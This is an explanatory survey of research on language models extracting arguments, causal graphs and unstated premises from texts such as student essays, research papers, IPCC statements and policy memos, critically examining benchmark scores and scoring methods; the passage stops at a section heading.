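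All these scores are for passages that someone had already extracted from their documents. The models did not have to find where an argument began or identify how one sentence related to another.

### Generating the components

Most earlier systems for finding claims and premises labeled either individual words or passages that people had already marked. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) had models reproduce the text with tags around each claim and premise, which set the boundaries and the labels at the same time.

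The researchers trained three open models on examples of the task. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did best on student essays, with an F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.886 for human annotators. The model learned from one fixed set of labels, so it can match them more closely than independent annotators match each other. Its higher score therefore does not make it a better judge than people, as Elguendouze and colleagues point out.

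The score also depends on how the researchers counted. Llama 3 reproduced only 92 percent of the text exactly, mostly because of formatting failures, and strict scoring left out words that no longer lined up with the original. When the researchers realigned the texts to recover more of those words, F1 fell to 0.845, below the human figure. The rewriting is a risk for anyone who wants an author's exact words. As a remedy, Elguendouze and colleagues suggest letting the model produce only the next word of the source or a tag.

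The same Llama model did worse on less orderly texts, scoring 0.709 on US presidential debates and 0.562 on informal web posts about education, even though it had been trained on texts of each kind. Without training, and given only a description of the task or a description plus one example, the three models almost always scored below 0.23. These are small models, two of them several years old, and a leading model would probably do better from instructions alone. But the 0.893 score on student essays is a poor guide to performance on policy memos, because most memos state their claims and reasons less explicitly.

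### Linking them

Pirozelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to turn raw text into a whole argument graph. Their system lists the argument's components and picks out the main conclusion. It then prompts the model to identify which components support or attack that conclusion, and repeats this for each component it finds. Optional steps search for undercuts and unstated premises.

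On 42 arguments from a textbook, averaging 332 characters, the system found the right conclusion 92.5 percent of the time. Its links were 80.6 percent accurate, though this figure excludes arguments where the system's graph and the textbook's shared fewer than two components.

On longer student essays, the F1 for links was 0.004. Much of this drop comes from the scoring rule. A component counts only if its boundaries exactly match the human annotation, and a link counts only if both of its components match. Under a looser rule that accepted 60 percent similarity, the system's F1 for finding components in the essays was about 0.82.

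Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding components is the main bottleneck, but linking them also seems hard. On the essays, the new system's F1 for links rose only to 0.229 even when the researchers supplied human-marked components. A 2022 system trained on such data scored 0.557 without that help. On medical abstracts, which are shorter, the new system scored 0.515 and the 2022 system 0.397, but only the new system had the advantage of human-marked components. The graphs also varied considerably between runs.

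In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) found that the hard part is deciding which passages to connect. When a model paired the right passages, it nearly always identified support correctly and usually identified attack correctly. Their best setup, an open model with 14 billion parameters and five worked examples, was tested on transcripts of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Its precision for links was 0.44 and its recall was 0.22, so it missed almost four in five links. Models mostly linked neighbouring passages and missed connections between distant ones. That would be a serious weakness when analysing a memo that qualifies a promise many pages after making it.

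Another study, *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), tested models on debates between people. A model that was only prompted tended to rely on surface wording. In 17.75 percent of the attacks it reported, speakers were attacking their own arguments. A method that also used the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer cut this to 7.17 percent. Some of these attacks may be correct, because people do sometimes qualify their own arguments.

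### Learning datasets instead of arguments

A high benchmark score is useful to a policy analyst only if it carries over to texts outside the benchmark. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether scores carry over on the most basic task, telling sentences that contain an argument from those that do not. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17, whose sources include medical abstracts, company earnings calls, Wikipedia and presidential debates. They drew 1,700 sentences from each dataset, half with an argument and half without.

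They tested four models: BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, which had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They trained each model on one dataset and then evaluated it on the test sets of all 17. In a second experiment, they trained each model on 16 datasets together and evaluated it on the test set of the one left out. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for arguments and the F1 for non-arguments. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

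| Training | Mean score | After deleting function words |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test, best model for each | 0.79 | |
| One dataset, averaged over all 17 tests | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| The 16 other datasets together | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.62 |

Most of what the models had learned transferred poorly to unfamiliar datasets. They scored below 0.79 in 97 percent of these tests and below 0.65 in 62 percent. Some models did better on sources similar to their training data. One trained on scientific papers about sustainable development, for example, scored 0.82 on medical abstracts.

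The deletion experiment helps explain the drop. Feger and colleagues removed punctuation and function words such as "because" and "against", about half the words in each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". If the models recognised how people construct arguments, their scores should have fallen sharply. In the tests across datasets, the scores of three of the four models fell by at most 0.02. WRAP's fell the most, by 0.05, which suggests that its extra training taught it something about structure. The models apparently relied on subject matter, since arguments and non-arguments in these datasets tend to use different content words.

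Results differed on one dataset, whose creators had selected arguments by searching for "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best model had learned this selection rule, so its score fell from 0.96 to 0.59 when those words were removed.

Part of the drop occurs because the datasets define an argument differently. Some label claims, while others label conclusions or evidence on a topic. A model that has correctly learned one definition will score lower on a dataset that uses another. Training on many datasets and training aimed at argument structure both reduced the drop, but neither eliminated it.

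### Whether larger models generalize better

Feger and colleagues tested no large language models, so their finding may not apply to GPT-5.2. Larger models seem to have narrowed the gap, at least at sorting sentences. GPT-5.2 was not specifically trained on UKP, yet it did far better than earlier systems that were. But UKP has been public since 2018, and some of it may have been in GPT-5.2's training data.

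*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks from 33 datasets and tests eleven models on them. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.597 on the argument-mining tasks, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.367. Model size helps less with the other tasks.

Ajjour and colleagues also trained eight open models on all but one of the tasks and tested them on the remaining one. The models detected insults aimed at an opponent easily, and the best scored only about 0.02 lower than when trained on that task. They had more trouble marking the argumentative passages in web texts, where the best score was 0.207 without training on the task and 0.270 with it. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without any of this training. The test required exact boundaries, so the scores probably understate the quality of the output.

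Bhargava and colleagues found the same weakness in linking. None of their setups did well on unfamiliar kinds of conversation. The best one kept most of its precision on Reddit discussions of the 2016 presidential debates, at 0.41, with recall of 0.17. On conversations from a cooperative mystery game, its precision fell to 0.27 and its recall to 0.08.

None of these studies repeats the 17-dataset experiment with a large language model, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested. The studies are good evidence that models became much better at sorting sentences as they grew. It is still an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 can also link distant passages in an unfamiliar kind of document.

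### How far people agree

Human annotators also disagree on these tasks, which limits what any score can mean. For UKP, Pietroń and colleagues report a kappa of 0.723, which is respectable, but the annotators still disagreed on many sentences.

They also had someone relabel all 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2 and the original annotators disagreed. This person considered 205 of them borderline. The new label matched the model's for 87 of the 442, and counting those as correct would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on this topic from about 78 to 82 percent. The other 355 were still errors. The check was a small pilot, and it could only raise the score because nobody relabelled the sentences on which the model and the annotators had agreed.

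As with causal graphs, scoring against a single reference can penalise a reasonable alternative. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their system often merged two statements that the textbook kept separate, without changing the meaning. They also had two people rate the graphs' faithfulness to the text from 1 to 3, accepting other valid readings. The average rating was 2.92, and the two raters gave the same rating 88 percent of the time. People may find it easier to agree that a graph is acceptable than to draw the same one, so such ratings are a more lenient test.

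Benchmark results can depend as much on what counts as a claim as on judgment about individual sentences. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) tested a claim detector on a collection of research papers that the detector had not been trained on. The detector found at least one supporting sentence for 62.3 percent of the central claims that annotators had marked. It also identified claims in many unmarked sentences, but the annotators had recorded only one to five claims per paper, so their labels could not be used to determine which of the extra claims were mistakes.

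## Benchmark tests of causal graph extraction

To turn a policy memo into a causal graph, a model must find the sentences that give reasons, choose the nodes, decide which arrows the text supports, and connect statements that may be pages apart. ReCITE, a benchmark that Saklad and colleagues built from 292 published papers, tests all of this at once. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, did best of the ten models they tested. Most of the links it drew had some support, but it missed about 70% of the links in the papers' own diagrams.

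### From a paper to its diagram

Saklad and colleagues searched two open-access publishers for papers that mention a "causal loop diagram" and kept those with a single legible diagram. The papers come from many fields, including environmental science, engineering and health, and average about 40,500 characters. The average diagram has 25 nodes and 37 links, and the largest has 140 nodes and 205 links. Economics students copied each diagram into a list of links to serve as the reference graph.

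Language models then cleaned up the text of each paper and removed anything that revealed the diagram, such as a table of its links. This precaution matters because a prompt that contains part of the answer can inflate a model's score. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that this partly explains favourable results in the related field of causal discovery. The models tested in ReCITE were given only the cleaned text and the number of nodes to draw.

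Saklad and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, as a judge, because software that compares names would miss that "farm earnings" in one graph may be "household income" in another. To measure precision, the judge looks for each link that the tested model drew in both the author's diagram and the text. It labels how well the link matches each source, a formula turns the labels into scores between 0 and 1, and the link gets the higher score. To measure recall, the judge looks for each link from the author's diagram in the model's graph. Missing a central link lowers recall more than missing a minor one.

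A link can count toward precision even if it isn't in the diagram, but recall is measured only against the diagram. Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter score that uses only the diagram and gives no partial credit. In a separate test, they gave the models the names of all the author's nodes and asked only for the links. The table shows how much Claude Opus 4.5's link scores depend on the method.

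| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, support from the diagram or the text | 0.853 | 0.305 | Not reported |
| Main test, diagram only | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| Author's nodes supplied, exact match with the diagram | 0.582 | 0.536 | 0.551 |

The paper's main result is an F1 of 0.535, but this figure combines links with nodes, and nodes are easier to get right. Opus 4.5 had a precision of 0.972 and a recall of 0.571 on nodes.

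### What a user would see

At the rates above, Opus 4.5 would draw about 30 links for a paper whose author's diagram has the average 37. Roughly 10 would match the author's links, 16 would have some support in the text but not be in the diagram, and 4 would have no support in either. The graph would lack the author's other 27 links. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over very different papers.

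An arrow in such a graph is usually a defensible reading of the text, though the author may not have considered it important enough to draw. Readers can infer very little about the author's beliefs from a missing arrow. Omissions harm a stress test more than doubtful arrows do, because an analyst can check a doubtful arrow against the memo but may never notice a missing one.

Drawing more links does not solve the problem. GPT 5.2 appears to have drawn more than Opus 4.5, but on the strict score its recall was only 0.290 and its precision fell to 0.258.

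The models seldom confused cause and effect. Saklad and colleagues report that no more than 1.1 percent of the links that matched the diagram had reversed arrows, though their breakdown seems to imply a figure closer to 3 percent for Opus 4.5. Either rate is low, which bears on Wu and colleagues' argument that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes because they predict each word from the words before it, whatever the causal order of events. But any sequence of words can be broken down that way, as they acknowledge, including one written by somebody who understands the causes perfectly. Their other argument, that irrelevant detail and long distances between cause and effect mislead models, better fits the large number of missing links.

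### Explicitness, length and nodes

The models scored much higher on papers whose text mentioned more of the nodes in their diagrams. DeepSeek R1, another language model, labelled every node in the reference graphs as explicit in the text, implicit or absent. For all ten models, F1 on the papers that mentioned the smallest share of their nodes was about half of F1 on the papers that mentioned the largest share.

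Paper length made little difference to F1. Depending on the model, scores on the longest quarter of papers ranged from 0.03 lower to 0.08 higher than on the shortest quarter, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.02 higher. Longer papers tend to mention more of their nodes, which may make up for the extra reading. Feedback loops did not matter either, as Opus 4.5 scored 0.535 on diagrams with loops and 0.534 on those without. A long memo that spells out its mechanisms may therefore be better material than a one-page summary that leaves them implicit.

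Saklad and colleagues illustrate implicit text with an invented report on a sports team. The athletes spent more time at the training facility, the coaches noticed better attitudes, and the results exceeded expectations. The expected graph has practice raising confidence and performance, and confidence raising performance. Most readers would draw those arrows, but the report only lists three things that happened in one season. Someone who recorded only what its author claimed would draw no arrows. Low recall on texts like this can mean that a model left out links the text doesn't state, which is what an analyst wants when the task is to report an argument rather than complete it.

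Supplying the author's nodes raised Opus 4.5's F1 on links from 0.297 to 0.551, the best score in that test, even though the test required exact matches. Saklad and colleagues conclude that supplying the nodes hardly helped, and that the main obstacle is therefore causal reasoning. But they compare 0.551 with the headline 0.535, which is misleading because the headline score also includes nodes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, they report a decline from 0.295 to 0.266, but its strict link score in the main test was only 0.111.

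Choosing the nodes therefore seems to be much of the difficulty. Opus 4.5 found 60 percent of the author's nodes under the strict score. If it found each node independently, it would have both ends of only 36 percent of the links (0.6 × 0.6), or somewhat more if the best-connected nodes are the easiest to find. An analyst might get a better graph by agreeing on a list of nodes before asking the model for links. Even when given the nodes, Opus 4.5 missed 46 percent of the author's links, so finding the links is also difficult.

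### Misses that the text explains

About 12 percent of the nodes in the reference graphs never appear in the cleaned text, even indirectly. A model that uses only the text cannot recover any link to or from these nodes. If they have as many links as the other nodes, and their links are spread at random, about 23 percent of all links include at least one absent node (1 − 0.877²). A model that read the text perfectly would then have a recall of about 0.77. Actual recall is far lower, so absent nodes explain only some of the missed links.

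Each reference graph also reflects one team's choice of what to draw. The paper's text may support dozens of links that the team left out to keep the diagram legible. This would explain why more than half of the links Opus 4.5 drew had support in the text but no match in the diagram. A second expert's diagram of each paper would show how much of the mismatch is error and how much is ordinary disagreement, but ReCITE has only one diagram per paper.

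The only comparison with a human involves one economist and one paper, about rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains. The paper calls land and climate "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production". In its diagram, rainfall, sunshine and arable land all lead to total grain output, which leads to the county's GDP. The economist drew arrows from all three to household income. DeepSeek R1 left out rainfall and sunshine and linked arable land to growing cash crops.

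Saklad and colleagues accept the economist's graph as a valid, broader version of the author's and take it as evidence that people can do the task. The economist did find three causes where a model found one, but an exact comparison would mark all three of the economist's links as wrong. Nobody has measured how experts would score on the whole benchmark, so a strict F1 of 0.297 might be far below what a careful person would achieve, or fairly close to it.

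The models may also have seen some of the papers in training. For three older models, Saklad and colleagues compared performance on papers published before and after the training data ended and found no significant difference. They did not run this check on Opus 4.5 or the other leading models.

### A language model as judge

To check their judge, Saklad and colleagues had other language models score some of the same graphs. The judges largely agreed on which graphs were better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.91 for each pair of judges. DeepSeek v3.2 also showed no sign of favouring graphs produced by the related model DeepSeek R1.

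The judges DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the graphs scores that differed by about 0.12 on average, and the paper contradicts itself about which judge gave higher scores. This difference is larger than the F1 gap between Opus 4.5 (0.535) and DeepSeek R1 (0.460). In a smaller check, four judges scored the same 41 graphs, but the average differences reported for the six pairs of judges are inconsistent with one another. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

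The test with supplied nodes gives some independent support for the ranking, because a program scored it instead of a judge. Opus 4.5 again came first, and the bottom four models were the same and in the same order.

None of these checks compares the judge with people. Language models learn from similar texts, so several judges could make the same mistake, such as accepting a link as "implied" because it is plausible in general, when nothing in the paper implies it. That would inflate the precision of 0.853 more than the recall, since only precision gives credit for support in the text. Before relying on such a judge, a team could have someone check a sample of the links it labelled as implied against the paper.

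### Scores for newer models

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published ReCITE scores for any model released after December 2025, when GPT 5.2 came out. Today's best models may well do better than the published scores, but how much better is unknown.

The nearest substitute uses similar measures on a different task. In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of variables and about 10,000 posts on each of two hurricanes, Irma and Harvey. Judging by the scores, there seem to have been only eight variables. To make the reference graph for each hurricane, the researchers took a general framework for storm damage and removed every link that official reports on that hurricane did not support.

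| Model | Hurricane | Link precision | Link recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Irma | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Harvey | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.3 | Irma | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | Harvey | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Recall is again lower than precision, even with few variables and newer models. But the reference graphs show links established in the official reports, and the posts may not mention all of them. xAI's Grok 4.3 may have had higher recall because it could also search social media for more posts. GPT-5.5 still produced some correct links when Jeong and colleagues gave it only posts with no information about the disaster, so a correct link does not necessarily come from the posts.

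### Complex causes in climate reports

One sentence of policy prose can contain many causal claims. *ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 statements from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate science for governments. It identifies 874 causal relations in 63 of the statements, an average of about 14 each.

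Some of these relations are stated within a phrase. A sentence about the damage "human-caused climate change" does to ecosystems also contains the claim that humans cause climate change. Other statements give examples of a general cause, such as sea level rise as one of several "slow-onset processes". A graph that treats the example and the general cause as separate nodes may count the same influence twice.

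Another statement attributes the loss of nearly half of the world's coastal wetlands to the combined effects of local human pressures, sea level rise, warming and extreme weather. Four separate arrows would not show that these causes act together, so Allein and colleagues record whether the text describes causes as combined, as well as where and when each relation holds. For example, the IPCC expects heavier rain and more flooding in most regions of Africa and Europe, but with more confidence for Africa.

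Two annotators with a background in linguistics and argumentation first labelled 11 statements separately. They agreed perfectly on which statements contained a causal claim. On the words that signalled the claims, their kappa was −0.075, slightly worse than chance, and agreement on the other details was also low. Often only one of them had noticed an implicit or nested relation. After discussion, each usually accepted the other's findings, so most differences were due to oversights or gaps in subject knowledge. For the remaining statements, one annotator drew up the relations and the other corrected them, which is faster but makes the reference labels depend more on one person.

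Allein and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1 on two tasks, one of which was to give the sign of each link. The average F1 was 0.87 when the model was given only the names of the cause and effect, and 0.86 when it was also given the IPCC statement. The statement did not help, presumably because the model's training data already covered links such as warming raising sea levels. A good score on signs may therefore be weak evidence of how closely a model follows the text, and a text whose author holds an unusual view would be a better test.

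The other task was to identify the events that belong to a causal chain, meaning a path of at least three events. GPT-5.1's F1 averaged 0.66 when it received the finished graph, and 0.45 when it received the statement and a list of events and had to infer the links itself. For comparison, marking every event as part of a chain would give an F1 of 0.37, since 115 of the 512 events were in one. In many statements that had no chain, GPT-5.1 marked just one or two events as belonging to one, even though a chain needs at least three. A short program can trace every path in a finished graph without error, so there is little reason to use a language model for that step.

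### Blame in political headlines

Scores are much higher when the text is short and states its claims explicitly. In *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, Paulina García-Corral studied how Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN assigned responsibility in 4,993 headlines about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Research assistants labelled 1,238 of them, and García-Corral used most of the labelled headlines to train two small BERT models. One detects whether a headline makes a causal claim, and the other marks the words that name the cause and the effect.

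The first model had an average F1 of 0.81 on 185 headlines set aside for testing, and the second had 0.93. García-Corral used the models' labels to measure whether each party to a war appeared more often as a cause or as an effect. All three outlets presented Russia and Israel more often as causes. Only Al Jazeera presented Palestine significantly more often as an effect.

These scores are not comparable with ReCITE's. A headline counted as causal only if it named both the cause and the effect, so the models never had to connect separate sentences or infer anything. They also learned from headlines about the same two wars. García-Corral warns that a model trained on headlines may not work well on other kinds of text. The method suits questions such as whom the media blame, which require many simple claims but not a complete argument.

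### When the author denies a cause

An extracted link can also be the opposite of what the author meant. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, point out that nearly all collections of causal sentences ignore statements that one thing did not cause another. Under the rules for PolitiCause, a collection of political texts, annotators instead label such statements as causal. For example, "The policy did not improve the situation" becomes a claim that the policy caused the lack of improvement, when it may only mean that the policy had no effect. García-Corral adapted the PolitiCause rules for the headlines, so the models trained on those headlines may have learned to treat such statements the same way.

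Authors can deny a causal link in many ways, some without the word "not". Hagen and colleagues list phrases such as "in vain", "coincidentally" and "despite". The denial can also be in a different clause from the claim, as in "It is wrong that A causes B." A denied link is different from a negative link, which is a causal link with a minus sign, as in "higher wages reduce employment". An author who writes "higher wages do not affect employment" is denying that there is any link.

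To measure the problem, Hagen and colleagues rewrote about half of the causal sentences in an existing news collection as denials. Two annotators labelled all 3,415 sentences as causal, denying a cause or neither, and their agreement on a sample of 300 had a kappa of 0.74. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, on the original collection, which has no label for denials, and then trained it again on the new one. The table shows how each version labelled the 105 denials among the sentences kept out of training.

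| Training | Labelled causal | Labelled not causal | Labelled as a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 50 | 55 | Not an option |
| Collection with denials | 3 | 3 | 99 |

Without the extra label, the model treated almost half of the denials as causal claims. Training on denials nearly eliminated this error but slightly reduced the number of real causal claims the model recognised, from 63 to 56 out of 80. Some of the rewritten sentences are odd, such as one about workers who went on strike "despite demanding a minimum pay", so denials in real texts may be harder or easier to spot.

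RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is much smaller than today's leading models, which probably handle "did not improve" far better, but this experiment did not test them. When Hagen and colleagues tried using language models for the rewriting, the models often produced a negative link instead of a denial, which suggests that some models still had difficulty with the distinction in 2025.

In policy arguments, the causal links that authors deny are often the most disputed ones. An advocate of a higher minimum wage might write that "employment kept growing despite the increase". If a model extracts a link from the increase to employment growth, the graph will contain a claim that is not in the sentence. If it extracts nothing, the graph omits that the advocate considered and rejected the idea that the increase would reduce employment. An ordinary causal graph cannot record a denial, because a missing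 arrow looks the same whether the author denied the link or never thought of it.

One remedy is to give denials their own type of arrow. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* does this for 807,335 titles of posts from a science forum on Reddit, producing a graph of 198,641 claims and denials. Each is linked to its source title, so the graph can include contradictory claims. Eight earlier collections in the paper's comparison, including Garg and Fetzer's, do not record denials.

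The same project shows that shortening a node's name can change a claim. One title reports that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy. Without "in infancy", the graph would imply that eating peanuts at any age may prevent the allergy. The software therefore keeps who, where and when in each node's name. A policy graph needs these details too, since "a higher minimum wage" may mean different things in a booming city and a poor rural county.

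## Tests of whether models find unstated assumptions

Researchers have tested models' guesses about unstated assumptions indirectly, because a text doesn't list what its author left out. They have checked whether a conclusion follows once the model adds a premise, whether the model's questions could undermine an argument, and whether the causal steps it fills in agree with climate science. A model can do well on all these tests without finding what the author assumed.

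Unstated assumptions are worth finding because readers often don't challenge them. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe a study of Italian campaign slogans that implied contestable claims, such as that the left would open the borders. Voters mostly did not challenge the implied claims, but they immediately resisted pilot versions of the slogans that stated the same claims outright.

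### Premises that complete the logic

One way to check a proposed premise is to have a computer test whether the conclusion now follows. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a claim and writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other.
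2. A parser turns each sentence into logical facts. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two facts, that a tiger walks and that the walking happens in the cage.
3. Other software treats facts with similar meanings as the same fact. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" score 0.85 for similarity, where 1 is identical, and that is close enough. The software also flags facts that contradict each other.
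4. A solver supposes that the premises are true and the claim is false. If the two are inconsistent, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tried this on two existing collections. One contains arguments, such as a reader's argument that comments add a lot to an article, so comment sections have not failed. The other contains very short stories with the middle missing. In one story, Jane teaches piano and spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing part is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim or ending followed, for 250 arguments and 250 stories where it should have.

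| What the solver received | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise only | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| Plus the collection's own missing premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| Plus one step written by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Plus three steps written by the model | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The test probably measures wording more than reasoning. Adding the collections' own premises hardly changed the result, although they are the correct answers by definition, while the model's steps appeared to do much better. A model writing towards a known claim tends to use words close to the claim's, which makes them easier for the software to match. The solver also accepted half of the story endings without any added premise, although the opening of a story rarely implies its ending.

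DeepSeek had also written chains that led away from each claim, and the system rejected some of them. With three steps, its best F1 on the arguments was 0.72 for rejecting bad chains and 0.58 for accepting good ones. Feng and Hunter note that they tested fixed candidates and did not evaluate what a model would come up with freely.

Feng and Hunter's next paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), used the 112 short texts that include the recycling argument. This time the software had to classify one passage as supporting another, attacking it or having no bearing on it. On 420 pairs, divided equally among the three relations, its accuracy was 42.6 percent with no added premises, 51.2 percent with one and 55.5 percent with a chain of four. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

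This improvement is hard to interpret because the prompt included whether the passage supported or attacked the claim before asking for the missing steps. Unrelated pairs got no added steps. The solver's results therefore partly reflected an answer the researchers had already given DeepSeek.

Asking a model for a longer chain of premises can change the argument. In one of the texts, the writer argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. When asked for a single premise, DeepSeek wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, that polluted air harms health, and that health hazards show inadequate waste management. The writer may only have meant that the smell is unpleasant. The longer chain turns a complaint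 about a nuisance into a claim about public health. A critic could attack that claim with emissions data without addressing the original point. Yet by the study's measure, chains of four steps did better than single premises.

### Valid, but not what the author meant

Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true". In the minimum-wage argument, that premise would be "if low-paid workers earn more, poverty will fall". The author would accept it, but it only restates the inference, so an analyst has nothing new to examine. Pastor and Oostdijk cite this as a well-known objection to using validity as the standard, since validity alone can't distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one.

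It can't rule out exaggeration either. An analyst could complete the same argument with "no employer will cut any jobs", which is easy to refute. But if the author assumes only that wage gains will outweigh job losses, refuting that claim would only attack a straw man.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, score validity and faithfulness separately. A faithful reconstruction preserves the argument's intent without adding or distorting information. They examined an earlier system that revised each reconstruction until a solver accepted it and a language model judged it faithful. All its reconstructions were valid, but it turned 80.6 percent of inductive arguments, whose premises only make the conclusion likely, into deductive ones, whose premises guarantee it.

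A single broad check for faithfulness also missed many errors. GPT-5.2 classified 44.2 percent of reconstructions as misrepresenting a premise, 48.3 percent as containing an unnecessary one and 20 percent as lacking an essential one. Some misrepresented premises were too general, as when "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". Policy arguments are easy to distort in this way. For example, a reconstruction might turn the claim that one minimum-wage increase will reduce poverty into the claim that every increase will.

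Ryu and colleagues built a new system that checks reconstructions separately for accuracy, completeness and unnecessary premises, and sends back those that fail for revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the system's reconstructions with those of other methods and chose the more faithful one in each pair. In the table, a figure below 50 percent in the last column means Claude chose the new system's reconstructions more often.

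| Method | Valid reconstructions | Wins on faithfulness against the new system, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, prompt only | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, prompt only | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| New system | 100% | |

The earlier system's reconstructions were all logically valid, yet it lost most of its comparisons, while two models given only a prompt came close to a draw despite many logical gaps. A solver may therefore add little for someone who wants to know what an author thinks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the comparisons and also generated the new system's reconstructions, which could have biased its choices, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the new system too. A human expert agreed with 89.2 percent of Claude's choices in a sample of 120. The expert and the models could only check the reconstructions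 against the text, because nobody asked the authors what they had assumed.

These reconstructions attribute many unstated claims to authors. In the collection of 3,175 arguments that Ryu and colleagues produced with their system, the average reconstruction has about eight premises, and GPT-5.2 classified 41 percent of premises as implicit, or roughly three per argument. However, language models wrote more than half of the original arguments.

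People also disagree about what is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about immigration or Covid-19 and decide whether it contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Annotators had to name the pattern of reasoning that connected the parts, a rule meant to keep them from reading in whatever they liked. Their agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In an earlier collection of online debates that Pastor and Oostdijk review, annotators wrote the missing premises in their own words, and only 32 percent of the words overlapped, though some of those premises may still have meant the same thing.

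Another method is to delete a sentence from a finished argument and ask a model to restore it. The researcher then knows the author held the missing claim. One such collection has about 40,000 examples from learners' essays. Pastor and Oostdijk object that these gaps are not natural. Writers usually leave out what they consider obvious or would rather not defend, but the deleted sentences are ones they chose to state. A model could restore such sentences well and still overlook the assumptions that policy authors leave out.

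### Critical questions

Asking a question such as "could employers cut jobs?" raises a possible assumption without attributing it to the author. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues developed a theory of which questions to ask of which arguments. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises it, the theory sorts everyday reasoning into argument schemes, common patterns such as arguing from an analogy or from an expert's opinion. Each scheme has its own critical questions about when the argument would fail, and the arguer has to answer them. For example, if someone cites Dr Smith to show that sunscreen is unnecessary in May, we can ask whether Dr Smith is an expert on skin and whether other experts agree.

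The minimum-wage argument fits two of these schemes, the argument from cause to effect and the argument from consequences. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) gives questions for both, adapted from a 2008 book by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. The table paraphrases each question and applies it to our example.

| Scheme | Critical question | Applied to the minimum wage |
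|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | Is there enough evidence that the cause reliably produces the effect? | Has poverty usually fallen after past increases? |
| Cause to effect | Could something else prevent the effect? | Could employers cut hours, or the state withdraw benefits? |
| Cause to effect | Does the causal claim rest only on a correlation? | Did states with high minimum wages have less poverty because their economies were growing? |
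| Consequences | Are the predicted consequences likely? | Will low-paid workers earn more over a whole year? |
| Consequences | Are there other consequences? | Will prices rise, or business owners lose income? |
| Consequences | Is it justified to call the consequences good or bad? | Is less poverty overall a good result if some families become poor? |

These questions cover the confounder and most of the side paths in the ten-link graph. The last one concerns values, which a causal graph leaves out. But none of the questions directly asks whether low-paid workers live in poor households, the support factor that determined how much job loss mattered in the stress test. Someone would have to think of it when answering "could something else prevent the effect?" Schemes list the kinds of problems to look for, but the reader or a language model still has to find the particular problem.

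### How useful the models' questions are

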